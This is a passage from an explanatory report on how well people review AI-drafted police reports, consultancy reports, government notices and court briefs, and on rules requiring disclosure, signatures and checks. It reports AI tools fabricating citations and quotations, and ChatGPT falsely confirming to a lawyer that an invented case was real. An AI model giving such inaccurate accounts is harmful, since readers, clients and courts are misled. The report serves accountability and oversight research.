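| If the reviewer misses one | The software reveals it and records a miss | The software refuses the report until he removes it |
| What the employer learns | A detection rate for test images | That the officer eventually found the nonsense |

When a police force plants errors in draft reports to test whether officers check them, the most important thing is that the errors resemble real ones. An officer can catch a planted mention of a squirrel by reading the whole text, which is better than nothing, but he doesn't have to remember whether the suspect said yes or merely grunted. The force could learn much more by changing a house number or attributing a statement to the wrong person.

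If misinformation in a report can alter memory, as Spearing and colleagues found, a realistic error such as a false house number might stay in the officer's memory after he deletes it. An absurd error like the squirrels doesn't carry this risk because no one will believe it. It might be safer to test officers on old reports, where a false memory could not affect a current case.

In principle, threat images should counter the prevalence effect and keep screeners alert, because people who regularly find test weapons continue to expect weapons. It is hard to prove that screeners also find more real weapons, because real bombs are too rare to give a useful detection rate and screeners may simply learn to recognise the test pictures.

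The evidence on text is limited and mixed. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, early errors did not make people more vigilant, but those errors came in a short burst with no feedback, unlike those in a test that continues throughout the job. The active-monitoring result in the police-report experiment is more encouraging, as it suggests that people check better when looking for errors is an explicit part of the task. Neither experiment tested absurd sentences or followed officers at work.

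### Drafts that nobody kept

Researchers need both the draft and the final report to measure how well officers review drafts. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights advocacy group, found that Axon's Draft One did not save the draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

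EFF argued that this made it impossible to tell whether the officer or the AI had written a false statement. An officer could blame the software for his own lie, or be blamed for its mistake. Logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed for it, but not what he changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of their AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it required in each one. Axon told a police force in Colorado about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

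Part of this criticism is now out of date. In response to new laws, Axon added a setting that keeps the original draft, and a report that lists those drafts. The setting is off unless a police force turns it on. It saves only the original draft, not later edits, but comparing that draft with the submitted report shows what changed.

Axon has offered to make a similar comparison. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes using software to remove personal information and then summarise the differences between drafts and submitted reports. This could show which mistakes officers often correct, but not which ones they miss, because a missed error appears in both versions. To find those, somebody would have to compare a sample of the final reports with the footage.

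### Time and accuracy in police trials

Officers who use Draft One often say that it saves time. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, users told Axon that they saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42 per cent of the usual writing time. Officers in Fresno, California, reported saving as much as 20 or 30 minutes, but their department had not formally analysed the savings when the local radio station KVPR covered its use of the program (2024).

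Police in Anchorage, Alaska, by contrast, decided after a free three-month trial not to continue using AI to draft reports for the time being. Their deputy chief told the city's assembly that reviewing the drafts had used up the time officers saved by not writing them, according to Early (2024), *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*. Officers also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud.

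The best measurement comes from *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department.

| Place | Basis for the result | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's customers | Officers' own estimates | About 22 minutes per report |
| Fresno | What officers told a sergeant | As much as 20 or 30 minutes |
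| Anchorage | The department's assessment of a trial | No significant saving |
| Manchester | Randomised trial | No meaningful saving |

Matt Barter, a police lieutenant and one of the researchers, thinks officers probably spent the time verifying and correcting the drafts. He told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that they also still had to enter data the AI could not handle. If he is right, it is partly good news that the drafts didn't save time, because it means officers were reviewing them.

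Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), drawing on reporting by Forbes, adds that Manchester's officers believed the program was faster, contrary to the data. That is a reason for caution about Bergens Tidende's estimates, which also come from people's impressions. The Techdirt article also describes a simpler Axon product, Form One, which fills in names and other details on forms. An officer in Lafayette complained that a form he used to complete by hand in 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to correct so many errors. Axon said the city had received early access to the tool. Checking a draft can't save much time when the document takes only half a minute to write, even if the reviewer knows the facts well.

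Clinics seem to save a little more time. Glauser cites a study of five American medical centres in which AI scribes reduced documentation time by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, which is useful but amounts to perhaps a minute per patient.

Evidence on the accuracy of police reports is more limited. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports written with and without Draft One. The experts gave the AI-assisted reports higher marks for terminology and coherence, and similar marks for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. They did not rate factual accuracy.

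In an independent experiment by Adams and other researchers, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing which had involved AI. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of about 22 years. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports were AI-assisted. Supervisors rated these as less accurate, a difference equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 36th percentile. They found no overall difference in quality and could not tell which reports had involved AI.

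The supervisors judged how accurate a report seemed, and the researchers did not count actual errors. With six ratings to compare, one difference of this size could also be due to chance, although all six pointed the same way. It is more revealing that the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, yet approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22 per cent. A second reviewer who was not at the scene may sense that something is missing but not know what, and so have no specific correction to request.

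Supporters argue that the software makes reports more complete. Users told the COPS Office, a part of the US Department of Justice that supports local policing, that it captures speech the officer did not notice or does not remember. This is probably true, but the software can also capture background speech that has nothing to do with the incident. In Heber City, Utah, it picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. If the film had been more realistic, the error might have been much harder to spot.

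Prosecutors rely on the officer to remove such errors. One in Utah told KSL's *AI revolution* that he knows a person has reviewed and edited an AI-generated report by the time it reaches him. He also pointed out that lawyers can check a report against the body-camera footage, which is an important protection if someone has time to watch it. Patients may not have a similar protection, because some AI scribes delete the recording of the consultation and leave only the note the doctor signed.

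## Failures in consulting, government and court documents

Readers of a consultancy report or court brief usually have to trust that somebody else checked it, unlike a doctor editing a draft note, who was in the room with the patient. When such a document is found to cite works that do not exist, the letters, hearings and rulings that follow can show which check failed and who noticed the errors. In nearly all the cases below, someone outside the organisation that wrote the document found them.

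### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. According to the Department of Finance, Deloitte was to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, then produce a statement of assurance and a final report with options for improvement.

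The final report, dated 4 July 2025, had more than 230 pages and 141 citations. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, came across a reference while reading it to a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

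A reader who didn't know Crawford's work could easily have accepted the references. She had published *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* with Federation Press in 2017. The report cited two nonexistent books by her, attributing both to the same publisher and giving both titles that began with "The Rule of Law".

Rudge alerted the press, and in late August the *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors, including an invented quotation attributed to a real Federal Court judgment, Amato v Commonwealth. On 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, the department posted a corrected version. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte had rewritten the reference list and deleted more than a dozen references and footnotes that did not lead to a real source. The new version also disclosed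 the use of Azure OpenAI, a language-model service.

Deloitte wrote in the new version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true of the parts that describe the software, but it is harder to accept for a report on whether the software complies with the law, because one of the deleted passages supposedly quoted a judge.

Correspondence in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* shows that Deloitte confirmed that AI tools it had used on the citations had probably contributed to the errors. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By its own account, then, the firm failed to follow its review process, rather than following it and missing the errors. The department also did not notice the errors before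 it published the report.

Deloitte gave up its last payment. Finance Department officials told a Senate hearing that this was A$97,587, or 22 per cent of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The officials also said they had learned of the errors from the media. By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

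The corrected second version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) also needed correcting. A third version replaced it on 3 February 2026, when the report had been under public scrutiny for five months.

### What a citation checker found in the same report

GPTZero later ran its citation checker on Deloitte's original text. In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui compared the results with an in-house expert's judgement. The tool and the expert agreed that 20 of the 141 citations were fabricated or unavailable online.

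Other people counted the errors differently.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tadros and Karp | Academic references that do not exist | 3 |
| Tadros and Karp | References and footnotes deleted because they led nowhere | More than a dozen |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Footnotes that cite a probable invention | 20 |
| The employment department | Suspect citations | More than 50 |

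Repetition explains some of the gap. The 20 footnotes cite only 13 different works, because one of Crawford's supposed books appears six times and a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" appears three times. That name combines a judge, Melissa Perry, with an academic, Natalie Cujes. The department's figure presumably also includes real sources with wrong details.

The tool marked seven more citations as uncertain, most of them flawed versions of real sources. It passed four others that the expert had flagged. Altogether, the tool flagged or marked as uncertain 27 of the 31 citations that either it or the expert had questioned. GPTZero does not list any sound citations that its tool marked as fake, so the comparison gives no false positive rate. The company sells the tool, and it ran this test after journalists had exposed the report. Even so, a check like this before publication would very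 probably have caught the Crawford books.

Two of the four citations that the tool passed show what it can miss. One gave the Amato judgment the number of an unrelated immigration case. The tool accepted it because Amato exists, and for the same reason an existence check would not have caught the report's fabricated quotation from the judgment. The other citation had a slightly wrong title for an article by the law professor Terry Carney. The tool found that title online in a government document that analysed Deloitte's false citations. As more people publish lists of fabricated references, checkers that search the web will need to tell whether a page is the cited source or a document that lists the citation as false.

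### Reports by other consultants

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health workforce plan it wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of C$1.6 million. According to Raconteur, the local news outlet The Independent reported in November 2025 that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist. As in Australia, the client had accepted the document.

KPMG's *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, had errors in its references and elsewhere. The report describes how companies around the world use AI to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source, while 28 had altered titles, authors or dates and 12 were too vague to trace.

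An altered title is weak evidence that a source was hallucinated, and KPMG's defenders could fairly call some of these formatting errors. But GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could trace supported the claims they were cited for. A side-by-side comparison shows that its verdicts on the citations and its verdicts on the claims depend little on each other.

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
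|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones did. The numbers are small, and GPTZero did not check every claim. Still, correcting all the titles would have left many of the case studies wrong. One said that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another cited an article about a Dutch telecoms company in which the "agents" are people.

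UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what a KPMG report said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors. These organizations were better placed than any checker to judge the case studies about them. KPMG then withdrew the report, according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG had checked the citations or claims, which is plausible but unproven. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed.

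The report had been public for about eight months when GPTZero investigated it in June 2026. By then, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found chatbots citing it. One widely repeated figure was that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month as the report, gave 71 per cent for what looks like the same question. The figures may have different origins, but an editor could have queried the difference after checking only KPMG's website.

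GPTZero also examined a 2025 report by EY Canada on fraud in loyalty schemes. According to Raconteur, 16 of the report's 27 citations were to sources that do not exist, and four more may not exist online. EY removed the report, saying that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it was not connected to any client work. That limits the harm, but it may also explain the lapse, since a firm has less reason to review a free marketing document as thoroughly as one a client pays for.

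### A health policy with seven footnotes

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the terms of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Every funded programme would have to teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

The department's notices supported body literacy with seven footnotes. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up each one and described the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) summarises her results.

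| Citations | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| 2 | No such article exists |
| 3 | The authors are real, but the named journals never published the articles |
| 2 | Not challenged |

Talmor also found the real articles that the three misattributed citations may have referred to, and they did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the notices had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

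In his opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the cited studies appeared "either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that the department had used AI. The errors mattered because the law requires most of the programme's money to go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. The department conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence" of body literacy standards in the country. A reviewer who knew the law could have become suspicious before looking up any footnotes, because such a new approach was unlikely to have much research behind it.

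### Invented cases in court

Fabricated sources first attracted wide attention in Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers suing an airline cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. One of the New York lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. This is an extreme form of shared error, since the same model produced the case and checked it. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

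Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think this is many, "all things considered".

Most of these cases do not show a failure of professional review, because they involve people representing themselves. Of the database's 1,492 entries from the United States in October, Vaquill counted 885 that involved self-represented people and 587 that involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 British entries, lists 64 per cent under self-represented people and 18 per cent under lawyers and law firms. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have nobody to review the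 draft and no subscription to a legal database.

The number of cases may have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better AI models. But some of the fall could disappear as he adds more cases, because he often learns of a decision long after the court makes it. His figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. At the end of 2025 the database contained only 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

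Large firms have more people to check a brief, but each may assume that another has done it. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates, a much larger international firm, who incorporated it into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage part of the case, looked up two of the cited decisions that interested him and could not find them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

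Wilner wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. Other judges have made such errors themselves. Charlotin's database includes a Colombian judge whose order contained two false quotations from case law, and the country's Supreme Court quashed the order in November 2025. In most court cases the judge is the last person to check a citation before it becomes part of a ruling, so only an appeal can catch an error the judge misses.

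A warning does not guarantee that the next check will be better. In Lacey, the lawyers removed the two cases that Wilner had questioned but refiled the brief with other false material still in it. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. An Indiana plaintiff without a lawyer asked the court for permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations, according to Charlotin.

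Deleting a false source can also leave the false claim in place. In the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established. The court did not accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up. Vaquill puts the total financial penalty at $110,204. Organisations that correct a report by replacing its footnotes run a similar risk, even if they act in good faith, because a claim first written without a real source may not be true.

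### False citations of unknown origin

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the defence lawyer had cited two cases that do not exist. She admitted this and accepted that she had not checked enough, but could not explain where the cases came from. She told the court that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief.

The court did not establish where the citations came from. It struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that her denial does not prove that AI played no part. A colleague could have used it, for example, or she could have copied the cases from a document that someone else had generated with AI. The citations could also have come from human error alone.

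The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case in its tracker of AI failures and named generative AI as the system responsible. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of a false citation, and its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial. Axis uses a model-based check that must find an exact quotation in the source, but an exact quotation may not support the category assigned to it. It is unclear whether software or a person made this mistake.

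Other lists are more explicit about the same uncertainty. Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. Lee warns that an entry in the British collection does not establish that anyone used AI. This uncertainty matters more for counting the harm that AI has done than for judging the review, because looking up the two cases in Smith would have shown that they were invented, whether by a person or by AI.

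### Experts, opponents and software

Rudge knew the subject well enough to spot the false Crawford book without a database. This kind of check is quick, but it depends on someone with the right knowledge happening to read the right page. Rudge might have missed an invented book by a software engineer. He also recognised only one of the 13 false sources. Journalists and officials found the others because his discovery gave them a reason to look.

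People who could spot an error may also never see the document. Staff at Transport for London could have told KPMG that its case study was wrong, but they had no particular reason to read a report on customer experience. KPMG could have sent each case study to the organisation it described, which would have taken little effort and been a better check than software could provide.

Opponents in court have both the document and a motive to check it. Talmor checked all seven footnotes because each false one helped her clients. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a 2026 divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, a woman asserted that AI had produced the numerous false citations in her former husband's brief. The court struck the brief, dismissed his appeal and referred his lawyer for discipline. Because a lawyer's mistake can end a client's appeal, clients may have as much reason as lawyers to care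 about citation checks.

This motive has limits. An opponent looks for errors that hurt the other side, so the two footnotes that Talmor did not challenge may also contain errors. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check. Most importantly, a consultancy report has no opponent. The consultancy wants to finish the job, and the client may not want to discover that it paid for a faulty report. An organisation could create an opponent by paying someone for each confirmed error, though this would also encourage trivial objections.

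Software can examine documents that no expert or opponent has reason to open. GPTZero says it found the KPMG report through an automated search. People then had to confirm the findings, and neither the tool nor the expert could resolve the twelve vague references. GPTZero warns that its tool has a relatively high false positive rate because it flags anything it cannot verify online. The company also benefits from the publicity when a famous firm is at fault, so its choice of targets does not show which firms make the most errors.

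The three methods work best in sequence. Software can check every reference in a report before publication, and several products now do this for legal citations. Someone who knows the subject can then read the claims that matter most. In most of these cases, the organisation that wrote the document could have done both checks itself but left them to outsiders.

### Why known failures give no failure rate

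These cases can't show how often human review fails, because they leave out both the reviews that worked and the failures that no outsider noticed.

Readers cannot tell from press coverage alone how common faulty reports are, without knowing what share of them outsiders find. Suppose consultants publish 1,000 AI-generated reports in a year and the press exposes 10 with fabricated references. If outsiders find every faulty report, 1 per cent of the reports are faulty. If they find one in twenty, 200 are faulty, or 20 per cent.

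Judging how well reviewers perform requires knowing how many drafts contained errors, and nobody outside the consultancies knows that. Even the true number of faulty reports that reach the public would not be enough. Ten published reports with fabricated references would mean that reviewers missed half of the faulty drafts if there were 20, but only 2 per cent if there were 500.

A rise in reported cases over time is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from worse reviewing, more use of AI or more people checking. Robert notes that Charlotin's coverage of the United States is particularly strong because American court records are more accessible, so the country's large share of the database does not prove that its lawyers are less careful than lawyers elsewhere.

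The cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can detect. Fabricated references dominate the list because anyone can check whether a cited book exists. A wrong total in a consultancy's spreadsheet or an inconvenient fact left out of its report may be more harmful, but only someone with the client's records could find it. None of these scandals began with an omission, probably because omissions are hard to see from outside, not because they are rare.

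After the Deloitte affair, Australian officials asked other departments that use the firm whether they had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law. This is a reasonable first step, but departments can report only the errors they have noticed. The government could learn more by choosing 50 past reports at random from all its consultants and paying people to look up every reference.

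## What rules require and what people say they do

Lawmakers and courts have mostly responded to errors like these by imposing duties on the people who use AI. A rule may require them to disclose the AI's involvement, sign for the text, keep the AI's draft or prove that somebody checked it. Disclosure alerts readers, and a signature identifies who is responsible for the text. A saved draft shows what the reviewer changed. Only proof of checking, such as a list of the sources the reviewer opened and what she found there, shows that a review took place, and few rules require it.

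In surveys, nearly everyone claims to check AI output already, but what they call checking often falls short of what the rules demand.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias named in the article.

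The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls mainly on the company that supplies the system. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a reviewer more time or a lighter workload. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness duty is difficult to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since training and instructions have not prevented the bias in experiments.

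Article 14 comes closest to requiring an actual check in its paragraph on remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. The article does not require disclosure to readers, a signature or saved drafts.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley says that law was published on 24 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Annex III areas include biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration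 and justice, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Most AI-generated reports, including the study of bed alarms, probably fall outside these areas. Court decisions are an exception, because the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists systems that draft judgments as an example of high-risk AI. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page also lists software that uses police reports and other records to assess the risk of domestic violence. An error that an officer leaves in a report could therefore affect a high-risk system later, whatever rules apply to drafting the report.

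A company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is necessary for compliance but doesn't affect a system's classification. Under the act's labelling rule, however, a proper review removes the duty to label.

### A label or a review

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest. An organisation is exempt if people have reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

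In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. A spelling check, an automated review or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. An article also does not qualify if a second AI system edits it and a person only corrects the grammar. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

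These conditions are sensible, and the consultancy's director would fail them if he read the bed-alarm report only for style. The publisher has to make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find, but it does not have to prove that each review took place. It can also demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, which requires a description of the publisher's procedures and staffing but no record of individual reviews.

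Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A regulator would still find it hard to show that an editor had only glanced at a particular text. A publisher that doesn't want an AI label on its work therefore has an incentive to describe a quick read as a review.

Much of what consultants write is outside this rule too. For example, the European Commission says a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance needs no label. The bed-alarm report would presumably be exempt as long as only the hospital could read it. If the hospital put it on its website, the rule might apply, because public health is a matter of public interest.

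### California's law on police reports

California requires more records than either EU rule does. *Penal Code section 13663*, which Senate Bill 524 added, requires every police force to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each such report must state that AI helped write it and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

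The force must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which audio and video the software drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present a mistake the officer corrected as something the officer once claimed.

Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, justified it by pointing to AI hallucinations. He argued in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that a police report can influence whether the state takes away someone's freedom. The police chiefs' association and an association of rank-and-file officers opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

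The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as first introduced, would have required a record of anyone who changed a report, but the final law does not. If a sergeant edits an officer's draft, comparing the first and final versions will show the change but not who made it. The law also doesn't require evidence that the officer watched the footage, and a signature does not prove that the officer read the report.

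### Court filings and government contracts

American lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The rule doesn't mention AI, but an invented case fails this test whether a person or an AI made it up.

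In 2023, after the Mata case, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr ordered everyone appearing in his court to file a certificate stating either that no filing would contain AI-drafted text or that a human would check any such text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The order specified how to check the text, which most rules do not. But lawyers filed the certificate when they first appeared in a case, before they had written most of their briefs, so it was a promise rather than a record of work done.

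The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that using AI would be no excuse. Even a detailed record of checking can be worthless if AI writes it, as the Indiana plaintiff's "Case Law Verification Index" showed.

Government buyers can ask consultants similar questions. The British Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Procurement* (2024) suggested asking bidders whether they had used AI to write their bids and, if so, to confirm that they had checked the answers for accuracy. It also suggested asking whether the service would involve AI. A consultancy could answer both questions honestly and still later deliver a report with invented sources, because the confirmation covers only the bid. A government could also withhold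 payment until the consultancy supplies a copy of every cited source with the relevant passage marked.

| Rule | Disclosure | Signature | Record of drafts | Proof of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No | No, though two people must confirm a biometric match |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless people review the text | No, but someone must hold editorial responsibility | No | No record of each review |
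| California, section 13663 | Yes | Yes | First AI draft | No |
| Federal Rule 11 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Starr's order | Yes, if the lawyer might use AI | A certificate in advance | No | No |
| British procurement questions | Yes, if the buyer asks | Confirmation that the bidder checked the bid | No | No |

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on abilities that research suggests people mostly lack, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring human oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy poor software, assign an employee to oversee it and point to that employee when someone complains.

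Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and then to let the public review the justification and evidence. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, similarly complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

Defenders of a duty to review can reply that somebody has to be responsible. If no one signs, the consultancy can blame the software company, which can blame the user. A signature also gives a reviewer a personal reason to be careful. Other lawyers have presumably noticed that those who paid penalties or faced discipline for citing invented cases could not pass the blame to ChatGPT.

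How far this deters carelessness depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lawyer can save $600 worth of time by not looking up her citations, but risks a $5,000 penalty, the amount in Mata. Financially, checking is worthwhile only if an unchecked brief has more than a 12 per cent chance of leading to a penalty (600/5,000). Professional discipline and embarrassment should lower that threshold considerably. A consultant faces a smaller risk because no opposing party is looking for mistakes.

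Green was writing about algorithms that inform government decisions, such as scores that predict whether someone will commit a crime. An employee often has no way to tell whether a score is right. Green's objection is much weaker for a lawyer who has to confirm that a case exists, because the lawyer can look it up. It is stronger for omissions, because a director who signs the bed-alarm report can't find out about the two extra nurses by reading it more carefully. A duty to review probably works best when it specifies a task the reviewer can do.

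### Measuring whether a rule reduces errors

Supporters of a rule should be able to show that documents contain fewer errors after it takes effect. None of the studies described above compared errors before and after a rule took effect, so the case for these rules still depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

California's law should make such research easier. Researchers could take a random sample of reports, check each one against the footage that the force has listed as its source, and use the AI's first draft to see which errors the officer removed. Finding a baseline is difficult because police forces did not have to keep drafts before 2026, and some could not even list the reports AI had helped to write. Researchers might have to compare California with states that have no such law.

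Researchers would also need a large sample. Suppose 8 per cent of signed reports contain a serious error and a rule halves this to 4 per cent. Researchers would have to check about 550 reports from each group against the footage to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. This is expensive but feasible, and they would learn far more about a rule this way than by counting the signatures collected under it.

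### What people mean by checking

TechRound describes a Censuswide survey of 1,000 British business decision makers for the technology company UnlikelyAI, in which 87 per cent said they trust AI outputs and 99 per cent said they check them. Because almost everyone said they check, the answer can't be used to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. Checking ranged from quick sense checks (18 per cent) to redoing some or all of the task by hand (20 per cent). A quick sense check would not catch the "Hartwell and Osei" reference or qualify as human review under the Commission's guidelines.

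Respondents estimated that staff spent two and a half hours a week verifying or redoing AI output. UnlikelyAI's headline figure is that this mistrust could be costing £29 billion in lost productivity. But time spent checking is wasted only if the output was correct or the check would not have found the error. Time spent removing a wrong dose from a clinical note, for example, is not wasted.

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that some British business leaders have one AI check another, based on a survey by the research company GWI. In the survey, 56 per cent of leaders said they had based a major decision on AI output that they later found was wrong or misleading. As a result, 35 per cent reported customer complaints and 26 per cent reported financial losses.

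The 56 per cent counts a leader who made one bad decision in five the same as one who made one in five hundred, so it is not an error rate. It also depends on what each leader considers "major", and it leaves out wrong insights that nobody has discovered. Leaders who treat the second AI's approval as final will keep any errors that both models miss.

An even quicker check is to ask the same AI whether it is sure. Digital Journal describes a poll by the technology company Telus Digital of 1,000 American adults who regularly use AI. Sixty per cent had asked an AI this kind of question, and 14 per cent said that the AI had changed its response. Only a quarter of that group thought the new answer was more accurate, and 26 per cent couldn't tell which answer was right. That means about 35 of the 1,000 people believed the question had improved the answer if the 14 per cent refers to everyone polled,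 or about 21 if it refers only to those who asked.

### Confidence and the errors people do not see

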